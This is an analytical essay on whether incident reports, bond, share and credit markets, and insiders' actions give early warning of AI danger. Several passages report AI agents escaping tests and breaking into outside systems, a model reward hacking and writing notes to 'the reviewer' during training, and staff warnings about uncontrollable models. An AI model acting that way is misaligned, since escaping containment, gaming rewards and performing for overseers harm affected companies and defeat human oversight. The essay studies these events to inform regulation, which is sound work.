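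The rules also have to specify who must report. New York identifies covered models partly by the computing power used to train them. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) argues that this misses agents, whose danger depends on how independently they work, where people use them and which tools they have. In June, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that freely available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads.

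Developers of open models cannot see what happens after someone downloads the models, so Matias and Zhang want reporting duties to extend along the supply chain to the businesses that build and run agents. This would close a gap, but small firms may lack the staff to recognise an incident. Matias and Zhang therefore also call for common standards and a cheap way to report.

Some harms have no single responsible system. In January, *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) criticised the draft Article 73 guidelines for assuming that one system causes one event. In Germany's fuel market, prices rose as pricing algorithms reacted to one another without any explicit agreement, and no single price change would have looked like an incident. The paper also called for a way for users, researchers and whistleblowers to report incidents,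 since outsiders may notice a pattern that no one company can see.

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report on how California should carry out its law, lists how to sort incident information among the state's most important early choices, along with which companies to cover and how much detail to require. Under the law, companies manage their own risks and public bodies can check their claims. The report therefore recommends that California build up its capacity for testing and assessment, and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. New York and Illinois have adopted similar laws, so a poor sorting system in California could spread to other states.

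The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

### The costs of reporting more

The most immediate problem is the number of reports a regulator would have to read. Digital Trends' *AI giants are probing ‘tens of thousands’ of security incidents*, citing unnamed sources quoted by Axios, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers are investigating tens of thousands of episodes, many of them undisclosed. Some are ordinary internal tests. If a regulator received 20,000 reports a year and spent an hour on each, it would need about 12 full-time staff to read them. If one report in 1,000 pointed to something serious, the staff would have to find 20 among the 20,000.

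Sorting rules could keep the volume of reports manageable. A company might report immediately when an agent contacts an outside system, takes control of internal machinery or escapes again by a method staff thought they had blocked. It could report routine cheating as a monthly count, along with the total number of runs. The regulator would then receive fewer documents and could calculate how often cheating occurs.

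Legal exposure is harder to deal with. Hoefer points out that a candid report records what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew. Those details help other developers prevent a repeat, but also help anyone suing or prosecuting the company. A safe harbour would reduce the incentive to stay vague, but a broad one could protect a company that had ignored obvious dangers. A reasonable compromise would stop authorities from using a report filed promptly as evidence but let them prove negligence from other records.

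Reports can also reveal weaknesses. An exact account of how an agent escaped could help an attacker or end up in a later model's training data. Companies can limit these risks by filing the details confidentially and publishing them once the weakness is fixed, as security researchers do with software flaws. But if too much stays secret, other companies may not learn that they have the same weakness.

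### Whether a regulator could act in time

The information regulators now receive would rarely let them act before harm occurs. California's main reporting categories require death, injury or catastrophe, the federal near-miss channel is voluntary, and subpoenas come after an incident is already known. The exception is when a company chooses to report early.

If OpenAI had been required to report near misses within 15 days, a report of what its staff saw around May 26 would have arrived by June 10, about a month before the Hugging Face breach. It is doubtful that anyone would have acted on it. OpenAI's own responders understood the behaviour better than a regulator could have from a written report, and they let the test continue on June 27. The report would have helped most if the law had also required an explanation before testing continued.

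The stronger argument for reporting is that one company's near miss can warn another. Irregular, the firm that built Anthropic's faulty hacking tests, also worked for other developers. During Irregular's tests, which were open to the internet, Anthropic's models reached real systems in January and April, Google's Gemini in May, and Meta's Muse Spark in July. A prompt report of the January incident could have given Google about four months to check its tests and Meta about six.

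No reporting deadline would have produced that warning, however, because Anthropic did not discover the January incident until August. Requiring companies to check network logs within days of each high-risk test might therefore alert regulators sooner than shortening the reporting deadline would.

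## Asset prices: what bond, share and credit markets have signalled

If enough investors came to fear an AI disaster, asset prices might move before regulators had read the first report. Investors have a strong reason to act quickly, because those who sell first after bad news usually lose least. They can also act on a suspicion of trouble at an AI company without proving it to anyone. Prices can change within minutes, and each one combines the views of many people who lose money if they are wrong.

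Investors can act only on what they know. OpenAI's staff saw agents using a message board in May 2026, but the public did not learn of the Hugging Face breach until July. Most investors could not have acted on the warning before then. Prices also move for many reasons, so a movement is useful as a warning only if someone can tell what caused it.

### What interest rates should do

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that long-term interest rates should rise if investors expect AI to bring either explosive growth or human extinction. People who expect to be much richer later, or dead, have less reason to save. With fewer people willing to lend, borrowers have to offer more. A standard approximation is

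r ≈ ρ + p + γg − ½γ²σ²

where

- r is the yearly return on a safe loan after inflation
- ρ is impatience, the extra return people want for waiting a year
- p is the yearly chance of a catastrophe after which nobody can use the repayment
- γ is aversion to risk, which also measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value to people as they get richer
- g is the expected yearly growth of consumption
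- σ is the uncertainty about that growth, measured as a standard deviation

A lender who sees a 1% chance that repayment will be worthless wants about one point more in interest. If γ is 2, each point of expected growth makes next year's extra dollar worth about 2% less to her, so she wants two points more. Uncertainty works the other way. Savings are most valuable to people who turn out poorer than expected, so a lender who is unsure of the future accepts a lower return. With γ at 2, the effects are:

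| Change in what investors expect | Effect on r |
|---|---|
| Growth of 3% a year instead of 1% | +4 points |
| A 1% yearly chance of catastrophe instead of none | +1 point |
| Uncertainty of 10% instead of 2% | −1.9 points |

A rise in rates therefore does not by itself show whether investors expect a boom or a disaster. A rise of one percentage point could reflect a 1% yearly chance of extinction or half a percentage point of extra growth. Steady rates are not conclusive either, because if uncertainty rose from 2% to 7% while the yearly chance of catastrophe rose from zero to 1%, their effects on rates would nearly cancel.

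The term p covers only disasters that make repayment worthless. A disaster that leaves people alive but poorer instead makes safe savings more valuable, which pushes interest rates down. Investors who feared a devastating AI cyberattack might therefore buy government bonds, while those who feared extinction would have less reason to hold them.

The evidence for the growth term is fairly good. Using inflation-linked bonds from the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, Chow and colleagues found that higher real rates (rates after inflation) tended to come before faster growth. In survey forecasts from 89 countries, higher expected growth was also associated with higher real rates. Support for the catastrophe term is less direct and comes from research on how the risk of death affects saving. Some people who fear a catastrophe may keep saving because their plans matter only if they survive.

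The growth term can also fail to raise interest rates. If people care mainly about how their consumption compares with their neighbours', a boom that enriches everyone equally gives them no reason to save less. The same is true if AI keeps producing new goods that people badly want.

In an earlier online post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish pointed out that 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low. Either investors did not expect transformative AI within that time, or the market was badly wrong. The question was still open in March 2026, when Halperin discussed in the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026) why interest rates did not yet reflect Silicon Valley's growth expectations.

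### Bond yields around model releases

The level of interest rates is hard to interpret, but rates might move when investors learn something about AI. Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, looked at 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. On average, yields on long-term US government bonds fell by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and were still lower six weeks later. The fall tended to begin 10 to 15 trading days before the release, possibly because outside testers already had some of the models.

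To check whether this was luck, Andrews and Farboodi drew 5,000 sets of random dates, with the same number in each year as the real releases. In a second test, they kept the real dates and shifted the yield record backwards and forwards in time. They corrected both tests for having examined many maturities at once. Over the 15 trading days on either side of a release, the probability of a result at least this extreme by chance was 3.9% in the first test and 8.0% in the second. Over 30 days on either side, it was 13% and 15%, so the evidence for the fall is stronger than the evidence that it lasted.

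The pattern is clearer when the releases are divided by how the median forecast for the arrival of general AI on the website Metaculus moved around them. The forecast date moved closer around 17 releases and further away around 13, and yields fell significantly only around the first group. In a third test, yields tended to fall more when the forecast moved further towards the present. Yields still fell around the first group when Andrews and Farboodi dropped any one, two or three releases, although for some combinations the fall was no longer statistically significant.

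So news of faster progress came with lower yields, the opposite of what Chow and colleagues' argument predicts. In a simple version of the formula, the average release implies that expected growth fell by 0.049 points a year, that the yearly chance of an extreme outcome fell by 0.098 points, or some mixture of the two. Either change alone would lower yields by the same amount, because with γ at 2 a change in growth counts twice. An "extreme outcome" means either a disaster that ends humanity or such abundance that money no longer matters, so a fall in its chance does not show that investors felt safer.

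Taken literally, the figures are hard to believe. Over 30 releases, investors' estimates of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome would have fallen by a total of 2.9 percentage points. Unless investors raised their estimates between releases, they must have started with a chance of at least 2.9% a year, or nearly 60% over 30 years. A change in that chance alone also could not explain why the yields of ordinary and inflation-linked bonds moved differently, because an extreme outcome would make both worthless.

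Several other explanations do not require a fall in expected growth for the economy as a whole. AI may enrich shareholders while holders of safe bonds expect to become poorer and so save more. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) summarises such a model by the economist Caleb Maresca, in which the safe rate falls to near zero even though growth rises from 2% to 11%. The gains from AI may also go to wealthy households, which save more of what they receive. Or faster growth may improve the US government's finances and make its bonds safer. This last explanation looks weakest, because the price of insurance against a US government default showed no strong pattern around the releases.

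Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) complicates all of these readings. It examined 47 releases, 23 of open-weight models and 24 of closed ones. Yields fell by about 0.1 points around the closed releases and rose by about 0.1 points around the open ones, so the effect of all releases together was close to zero. How good a model was, how far it lagged behind the best and whether a Chinese company had made it did not explain the difference.

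If investors were reacting simply to more capable AI, open and closed releases should have moved yields in the same direction. Investors might think open models are more dangerous, because anyone can remove the safeguards, or better for growth, because any business can use them, but either belief would raise yields. Open and closed releases might also have coincided with different economic news, and Björkegren stresses how little data there is.

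These effects are too small to identify in the yield changes after a single release. Suppose yields typically move 0.06 percentage points a day for unrelated reasons. Over 30 trading days they would drift by about 0.06 × √30 ≈ 0.33 points, three times the average effect of a release. Larger changes over longer periods are also hard to attribute to AI. Long-term US yields averaged about 4.25% in 2023 and 2024, by Björkegren's figures, and the ten-year yield was 5.19% on October 14, 2026, according to ABC Money's *CoreWeave Credit Default Swaps Hit Record 1,038bp* (2026). That rise could reflect expectations of an AI boom or disaster, but it could also reflect higher expected inflation, since war in the Gulf had been pushing up oil prices.

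### Fear and hope in share prices

Share prices might be a more specific signal, because companies differ in how much they would suffer from particular AI risks. Economists call a risk "priced" when shares more exposed to it earn higher average returns, which compensate investors for bearing it. Shen (2026), in *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, looked for these higher returns using 7,787 *Wall Street Journal* articles from 2016 to 2025. She sorted recurring themes in the articles into the seven areas of the MIT AI Risk Repository and measured how each company's shares moved when coverage of an area unexpectedly rose or fell.

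Four areas produced a usable measure: privacy and security, misinformation, malicious use, and social and environmental harm. Only misinformation was reliably priced. The shares most sensitive to the misinformation measure beat the least sensitive by about 0.5% a month after standard adjustments, or roughly 6% a year. But this measure peaked mainly on policy news, such as the EU AI Act, US executive orders and companies' voluntary safety commitments. Shen concludes that investors were probably responding to how clear the rules were, which is different from how much harm misinformation does.

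Shen could not test whether investors price the area closest to the dangers of escaping or misaligned agents, "AI system safety, failures, and limitations", because it produced no active measure. Her data also end before the breakouts of 2026. Even a positive result would have shown only that investors demanded payment for the risk over ten years, not when the danger rose.

A high price for AI shares can also reflect fear of AI. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) models investors who buy AI shares partly as insurance against AI taking their income. In the paper's main example, a sudden advance makes the whole economy 50% richer but halves the fraction that goes to an ordinary household, so the household's consumption falls by a quarter. AI companies' portion of all dividends rises from 15% to 32%, so their dividends more than triple while those of other companies grow by 20%. Because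 AI shares pay most when the household is poorest, it will pay extra for them. With a 1% chance of such an event each year, AI shares cost about twice as much per dollar of dividends as other shares.

A rising AI share price could therefore mean that investors expect large profits, or that they fear for their jobs. Extinction risk shrinks the premium, since insurance is worthless to investors who would not survive to collect it. Chow and colleagues add that even a pure boom has an uncertain effect on shares, because higher interest rates make distant profits worth less today. Chen demonstrates a possible mechanism but does not estimate how much of today's prices it explains. AI agents wrote most of his paper from his specification, and he reports that a separate proposition in it is wrong as stated.

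### Price moves after the incidents of 2026

KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists six safety episodes from July 21 to September 28. The available price reports show little reaction in share prices when companies disclosed the breakouts, which suggests that investors did not treat them as signs of wider danger.

OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach on July 21. The next day the S&P 500 share index fell 0.1% and the technology-heavy Nasdaq fell 0.6%. ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Wednesday 7/22/2026* (2026) reported that the main indexes had barely moved. The Business Times' *Wall Street indices dip with technology earnings, rising oil in focus* attributes the day's moves to company results and fighting in the Middle East.

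Software shares fell 2.5% that day, according to RTTNews' *Major U.S. Stock Indexes Finish Choppy Trading Day In Negative Territory* (2026), but this is poor evidence of a reaction. Although software companies would have reason to worry about AI that can hack, their shares had already been weak, and shares in computer hardware, which depend just as much on AI, rose strongly. It was also a single day's fall in one industry, when several large companies were about to publish their results.

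Meta's case is clearer because its shares were already trading when it disclosed, on August 5, that its own model had broken into another company's systems. *Meta-Aktie stabil* (roughly, "Meta shares steady") reports that the shares were down 0.09% in trading before the market opened. This is effectively no change, although few people trade at that hour. Anthropic's July 30 disclosure could not move its share price because its shares did not start trading until November 19.

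These observations can't rule out a small effect. If a share typically moves 2% on an ordinary day, the average move across six incidents has a margin of error of more than 1.5 percentage points either way. But investors who understood the incidents perfectly well and expected them to cost little would also produce a small effect. For a company worth $1.5 trillion, even a 1% fall means investors expect to lose $15 billion, and none of the breakouts came close to costing a developer that much.

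The largest move was a rise in Anthropic's shares, which closed up 15.9% on November 30. That day the company announced that it was delaying the training of its next model to improve security and alignment, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* gives two reasons to doubt that investors were rewarding caution. Funds that track the MSCI share indexes had to buy the stock at that day's close, and Anthropic had already mentioned a delay in its October share-sale filing. The shares were up only about 7% in the morning, so more than half of the rise came later, which fits heavy buying near the close. At most, the episode suggests that investors did not expect a six-week delay to hurt the company much.

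### The cost of insuring AI debt

Credit markets have given a much stronger signal. A credit default swap is a contract that pays out if a borrower fails to repay its debt. Its yearly price, called the spread, is quoted in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point, of the debt insured. At a spread of 288 basis points, insuring $100 of debt costs $2.88 a year.

The price of insuring against default by companies that borrow to build AI data centres has risen for more than a year. The Los Angeles Times' *Morgan Stanley warns Oracle its credit protection nearing record high* (2025) gives an early figure for the cloud company Oracle. Westbrook's *Cost of AI default insurance spikes as data centre confidence wobbles* gives prices for mid-October 2026, and *KI-Schulden* (roughly "AI debts", 2026) gives prices for late November.

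| Borrower | Autumn 2025 | Mid-October 2026 | Late November 2026 | Implied chance of default within five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing power | About 390 | 1,038 to 1,194 | 1,314 | 67% |
| SoftBank, an AI investor | – | 424 | 501 | 34% |
| Oracle | 125 | 288 | 356 | 26% |
| Alphabet, Google's parent company | – | – | 94 | 8% |

The range for CoreWeave in October reflects disagreement among data providers, which ABC Money describes as normal because dealers trade these contracts privately. The last column uses a common approximation:

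chance of default = 1 − e^(−S × T ÷ (1 − R))

Here S is the spread as a fraction, T is the number of years and R is the share of their money that lenders would recover, which the table assumes is 40%. For CoreWeave, S × T is 0.657, and dividing by 0.6 gives about 1.1, which leads to 67%. The same price would imply 56% if lenders expected to recover only 20%, and 81% if they expected to recover 60%.

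Even with the right recovery rate, the formula overstates the chance of default, because sellers of protection charge extra for a risk that would hit many of their investments at once. An 8% chance that Alphabet will default by 2031 looks far too high, and much of the company's spread is probably this extra charge. A few large trades can also move prices in such a thin market.

Some investors buy credit-default swaps for reasons other than worry about the borrower. Mint's *A Hedge Against AI Crash Emerges as Oracle CDS Market Explodes* reports that by November 2025 traders were buying Oracle's swaps as a bet against the whole AI boom, though few expected Oracle to default. About $5 billion of the swaps were traded in seven weeks, up from little more than $200 million in the same period a year earlier. Morgan Stanley's analysts thought even more of the demand came from banks making construction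 loans for Oracle's future data centres.

### Financial overreach or danger

Analysts give financial reasons for the rising spreads. CoreWeave's revenue more than doubled from a year earlier to nearly $2.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, but the company lost $626 million and had about $52 billion in debts and leases. The Daily Upside's *Is CoreWeave’s Tapestry of Debt Unraveling?* cites a forecast by the research firm Gartner that data-centre operators will need $8.5 trillion to cover their costs through 2030, while AI revenue will reach only $3.6 trillion in that time. Larger companies face a milder form of the same problem. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) calculate that the five largest US technology firms spent $380 billion on investment in 2025 and risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow to match.

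The ranking of the borrowers also suggests that lenders are worried mainly about debt. CoreWeave, SoftBank and Oracle have much higher spreads than Meta and Google's parent company, although none of the three developed the models in the known breakouts. Google's and Meta's models did break into other companies' systems, so if lenders were worried mainly about unsafe models, the order should be closer to the reverse. The timing also fits a concern about debt, because Oracle's spread had already tripled by November 2025, eight months before the Hugging Face breach became public.

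Safety could still affect these prices indirectly. If a serious incident led governments to halt the training of large models, data centres would lose customers and their owners might be unable to repay their loans. A good test would compare the change in AI borrowers' credit spreads after an unexpected pause, such as the one OpenAI began on September 20, with the change for equally indebted companies outside AI. If only the AI borrowers' spreads widened, that would suggest lenders had begun to take a safety-related slowdown seriously.

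Financial trouble also has no clear effect on danger. In late November, CoreWeave's bonds due in 2031 yielded almost 18%, up from 9.75% at issue. Borrowing $10 billion at the higher rate would cost about $800 million more a year, which would slow construction and might give safety work time to catch up. But an AI developer that is short of money may also release models sooner and spend less on testing them. A rising spread is a reasonable early warning of defaults, but a safety regulator can use it mainly to see which companies may soon come under pressure to cut corners.

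### Harms that prices leave out

Investors might see a danger clearly and still have no reason to sell, because a share price reflects only the losses that shareholders expect to bear. Suppose a hypothetical AI company worth $50 billion has a 1% chance each year of causing an accident that does $500 billion of damage to other people. The expected damage is $5 billion a year. Shareholders cannot lose more than the company is worth, so even if the accident bankrupts it, their expected loss is $500 million a year, a tenth of the total. If the company could settle all claims for $1 billion, their expected loss would be $10 million a year, or 0.02% of its value, which is too small to notice in the share price.

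Stricter liability would make the price reflect more of the true risk, but only for losses up to the value of the company. Government bonds avoid this limit because a disaster large enough to harm the whole economy would affect everyone who lends or saves. They have a different weakness as a signal of extinction risk.

Suppose an investor is convinced that the yearly chance of extinction is one percentage point higher than others think. By the formula, long-term interest rates should be one point higher, and a 20-year bond that pays everything at the end should be about 18% cheaper. She can bet on that fall, but she profits only if other investors come to agree with her while there is still time to spend the money. She could avoid the wait by borrowing heavily and spending the money now, but lenders limit how much one person can borrow. A few well-informed pessimists may therefore hardly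 move the price.

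## Conduct of those with a stake: staff, executives, investors and insurers

An AI company's staff and executives know much more than traders, who see only public information, and lenders and insurers can ask questions before they commit money. Their statements about danger are hard to weigh, because a warning can attract recruits or favourable laws and a reassurance can attract investors. Their actions are better evidence when they involve a sacrifice, since people have little reason to give something up to avoid a danger they don't believe in.

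How much an act reveals depends on how much more often worried people do it than unworried people. Suppose observers think there is a 20% chance that a company's leaders have seen serious evidence of danger. With these invented figures, three observations would change that estimate as follows:

| Observation | How likely if they have seen it | How likely if they have not | Revised chance |
|---|---|---|---|
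| They publish an essay on AI risk | 90% | 80% | 22% |
| They halt a profitable product for a month | 30% | 3% | 71% |
| They do not halt anything | 70% | 97% | 15% |

The essay reveals little because most companies would publish one anyway. The lack of a halt also reveals little, because leaders usually carry on even when they have serious evidence. A halt can have other causes, such as a lawsuit or a chip shortage. If those causes raised the 3% to 15%, a halt would raise the estimate only to 33%.

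### Staff letters and departures

On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published the statement "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary, but did not ask for a slowdown now. More than 1,200 people, including senior executives, had signed by the next day (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi argues that companies and governments must prepare early, because if they wait until they need to slow down, they will be unable to coordinate or will have to use much worse methods.

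Employees risked little by signing, because OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, according to a round-up by The AI Daily Brief. The letter came a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, so it gave no early warning of that failure. It does show that concern extends well beyond the safety teams, although only a minority of employees signed. Anthropic alone had about 5,300 employees two months later.

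Staff who resign give up more. In September, the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and wrote that it and OpenAI, his previous employer, were "gambling with our lives". Anthropic's shares began trading about ten weeks later, so its staff had a strong financial reason to stay. According to WYSO's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026), Coxon was concerned because he saw how fast the systems were improving while nobody yet knew how to control them safely. His resignation is good evidence of what one insider believed, but it did not reveal a particular fault that anyone could check, and Coxon himself cited the Hugging Face attack as a warning shot.

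The number of departures would be a poor indicator. If 10% of Anthropic's staff left each year for ordinary reasons, about ten people would leave every week, and journalists could always find one with misgivings. It would be better to compare the departure rates of safety staff and other staff, and to record what each person gave up by leaving.

By November the warnings had become more alarming. A publisher's note in *Society Is Not Software* (Littlejohn) quotes an Axios report that many employees no longer believed their companies' unreleased models could be safely released. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board speaking for himself, who saw "a reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people or overthrows the government. Christiano risks more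 by speaking under his own name than employees do by voicing doubts anonymously, and his forecast can be checked around May 2027. Most people in the AI safety community expect such extreme risks to be a few years away, according to the same article.

### How often staff warnings came first

The public record contains few staff warnings that anyone can score:

| Warning | What followed | Result |
|---|---|---|
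| June 2024: former OpenAI staff say AI companies retaliate against people who raise safety concerns | They named no particular failure to come | Cannot be scored |
| February 2025: Anthropic's safety staff warn that Claude 3.7 Sonnet might help people make biological weapons | Almost a week of tests cleared the model | False alarm |
| April 2025: OpenAI's testers say the GPT-4o update feels slightly off | OpenAI withdrew the update for sycophancy | Hit, with days of notice |
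| July 2026: "Pacing the Frontier" | The Hugging Face breach had already happened | Too late |
| September 2026: Coxon's resignation | No later failure clearly matches it | Open |
| November 2026: doubts about unreleased models | Nothing yet | Open |

One hit and one false alarm are far too few to estimate a hit rate. Both warnings came from people judging a particular model shortly before its release, so their concerns were specific enough to test.

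Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), citing Bloomberg, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, delayed the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet although rivals were preparing their own models and he was closing an investment round that valued the company at more than $61 billion. He called the decision painful. The concern behind the delay proved to be a false alarm, which did little harm. Anthropic later wrote that the model had a different fault, a tendency to reward hack, which the company had not detected until late in training.

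### Protection for whistleblowers

Staff who see a danger may stay silent because speaking up could end their careers. Former OpenAI employees argued in a 2024 letter that existing whistleblower protection was not enough (The Verge, *Former OpenAI employees say whistleblower protection on AI safety is not enough*). Ordinary protections mostly cover reports of illegal acts, but much of what worries AI staff is legal.

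California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, closes part of this gap. It protects only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Developers of the most advanced models may not punish them for reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law itself. Large developers must also offer them an anonymous internal channel. But the law counts only very large harms as catastrophic, so an OpenAI employee who saw agents using a message board in May 2026 would have struggled to show that the danger was large enough.

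Protecting whistleblowers makes speaking up less risky, so the fact that someone did so is weaker evidence of a problem. The protection is still worthwhile because a whistleblower can hand over logs and messages that a regulator can check, and those are convincing even if the person risked little by reporting.

### Pauses in training and testing

Executives can stop work, which costs more than signing a letter. In 2026 both leading companies did so several times:

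| Company and date | What it stopped | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February | Discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview | Signs of reward hacking |
| Anthropic, April | Changes to its reinforcement-learning environments, for about a month | Faults were appearing faster than staff could fix them |
| Anthropic, after the July incidents | Hacking tests of unreleased models, and higher-risk training environments for several weeks | Break-ins by its own models |
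| OpenAI, August | Some reinforcement learning, for two weeks | The Hugging Face breach |
| OpenAI, September 20 to October 1 | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | A research model reached the internet |
| Anthropic, November to January | The start of its next model's pretraining | No incident, according to the company |

A pause after a public incident reveals little that the incident hasn't already. Anthropic's decisions in February and April are more informative because they responded to early signs. In February, the model had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" in its work, even when nobody had mentioned a reviewer. Anthropic went back to a version from three days earlier, before the model had learned the habit, and changed the training environments.

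By spring Anthropic was producing training environments faster than its systems could vet them. During the April freeze it flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems such as broken tasks or rewards a model could get by cheating. Few companies have described development outrunning safeguards so directly. If a company adds 1,000 environments a month and can properly check 800, the unchecked backlog grows by 200 a month, and anyone who tracks it can see the problem growing long before a model misbehaves.

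Around the same time, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams paused most new features. This was expensive, so it is good evidence that the company believed its internal assessment. But Anthropic described most of it only on August 31, after the break-ins had become public. If outsiders had known in April, they would have had about three months' notice before the July discoveries. The company also drew too narrow a lesson, because the effort left out tests run by outside firms, where the break-ins happened.

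The later pauses were also limited. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* reports that neither company was stopping. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit working on AI standards, told Fortune (2026) that such pauses were a good first step but the industry needed slowdowns that outsiders could predict and verify. He also thought serious preventive controls were still missing.

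OpenAI's decision in September to postpone its share listing until 2027 also looks costly. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, cited safety. *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) contrasts this with the conduct of Amodei, describing him as very concerned about AI but not concerned enough to delay Anthropic's listing. The comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because a company can have many reasons to postpone a listing, including its finances and the state of the market, and postponing does not by itself slow research. A chief executive who goes ahead with a listing may still be sincere about safety if he believes the money will help a careful company stay ahead.

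### What a six-week delay is worth

Anthropic's latest delay is to pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns from a very large body of data. Amodei called the six-week delay "substantial" because US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He promised to extend it if safety work was not satisfactory by January.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the 42-day delay will postpone dangerous abilities by a median of only two to three days, or about 6% of its length. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks the group's model slightly underestimates the effect. The effect is small mainly because Anthropic's research continues during the delay. Staff can still improve algorithms and later stages of training, so the next model may start late but from a better design.

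The group expects more from waiting periods, during which a company may not use a new model to help build its successors. Amodei has committed Anthropic to 14 days as an experiment and wants a law requiring 60 to 90. The group's median estimates, which are very uncertain, are:

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
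| 14 days, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days, from January 2027 | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

A wait works better because it applies to each new model and so slows the loop in which AI speeds up AI research. The estimate for the longer wait generously assumes that the wait covers every small improvement.

Delaying a release may hurt a company more than it helps everyone else. Anthropic could lose customers by releasing its next model six weeks late, even if the delay barely postpones the danger. In that case, the delay is more useful as evidence that the company is concerned than as a precaution.

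Anthropic's training delay is useful evidence only if it happened. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day training starts. But the company had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in its share-sale filing, where a false statement carries legal risk, so Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic probably did move something. The 14-day rule is harder to trust because it exempts safety and security work, and Anthropic decides what counts as such work.

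Anthropic made a more convincing sacrifice earlier in the year by delaying a finished product. Amodei wrote in October that the company had held back Mythos from February to June and had probably given up a significant part of a lead of several months over its rivals.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry shapes regulation to its own advantage, for instance by obtaining rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's lead adviser on AI, accused the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Axios reported in December 2026 that Sacks had also called Amodei's new proposals regulatory capture.

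One argument for the charge is timing. Tech Trenches lists warnings from Anthropic during 2026 and finds each of them close to a product launch or a financing event, while admitting that it cannot prove anyone planned this. Such events are frequent, so the overlap means little. If a company has twelve launches or financings a year on random dates, the chance that any given day falls within ten days of one is

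1 − (1 − 21/365)¹² ≈ 51%

A leaked draft bill is better evidence. In October 2026, while Amodei was publicly calling for strong oversight, Politico reported that Anthropic had been promoting a bill in Congress that would have overridden state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Under the draft, only the Commerce Department could have asked a judge to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Two days later, an Anthropic policy lead said the company would update the wording on state law. In his November essay, Amodei wrote that a federal law should mainly set a minimum and let states go further in most areas.

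In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, Albergotti (2025) replies to Sacks that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it" and that the two sides really disagree about the technology. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei writes that Anthropic has advocated regulation even when this brought accusations of regulatory capture. Neither reply proves much, since an insincere company would also say it was sincere.

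The content of the proposals is more informative about motive. A mandatory waiting period would hurt the leading companies most, including Anthropic, because it would restrict the use of their new models. Someone who only wanted to keep out rivals would probably not choose that rule. Mandatory testing and resident evaluators are more consistent with that motive, because a company with $81 billion from its share sale can afford them far more easily than a newcomer trying to catch up.

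Anthropic also has an ordinary commercial reason to want stricter rules for its competitors. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes Anthropic's warning to investors that a serious incident involving any company's AI could bring a public backlash and sweeping regulation. A company can both fear the danger and profit from the rules. The commercial motive matters when legislators write the details of those rules, but it doesn't show whether the danger is real.

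### What outside assessors may see and publish

Admitting outside assessors costs a company something if they can publish what they find. Anthropic's October announcement and OpenAI's in November set these terms:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who has access | Six METR staff; other evaluators get less | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Extent | "Employee-like" | A scope agreed with each group |
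| Right to publish | Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports | The groups publish independently |
| Company's control | Can require narrow redactions | Can redact confidential information and request delays |

Anthropic's terms give one group broader access, while OpenAI's provide for more groups with narrower tasks. Several assessors with different methods are less likely to all miss the same problem, but a danger could go unexamined if it is outside all of their agreed scopes.

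For METR's study of how fast Anthropic is improving its models, four researchers spent 11 weeks at the company. Anthropic's redactions to their report were limited, but they removed the most important evidence. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish explained that the material was proprietary and could have helped competitors speed up their own research. That reason is believable and arguably responsible, but without the evidence readers can't judge the study's main conclusion for themselves.

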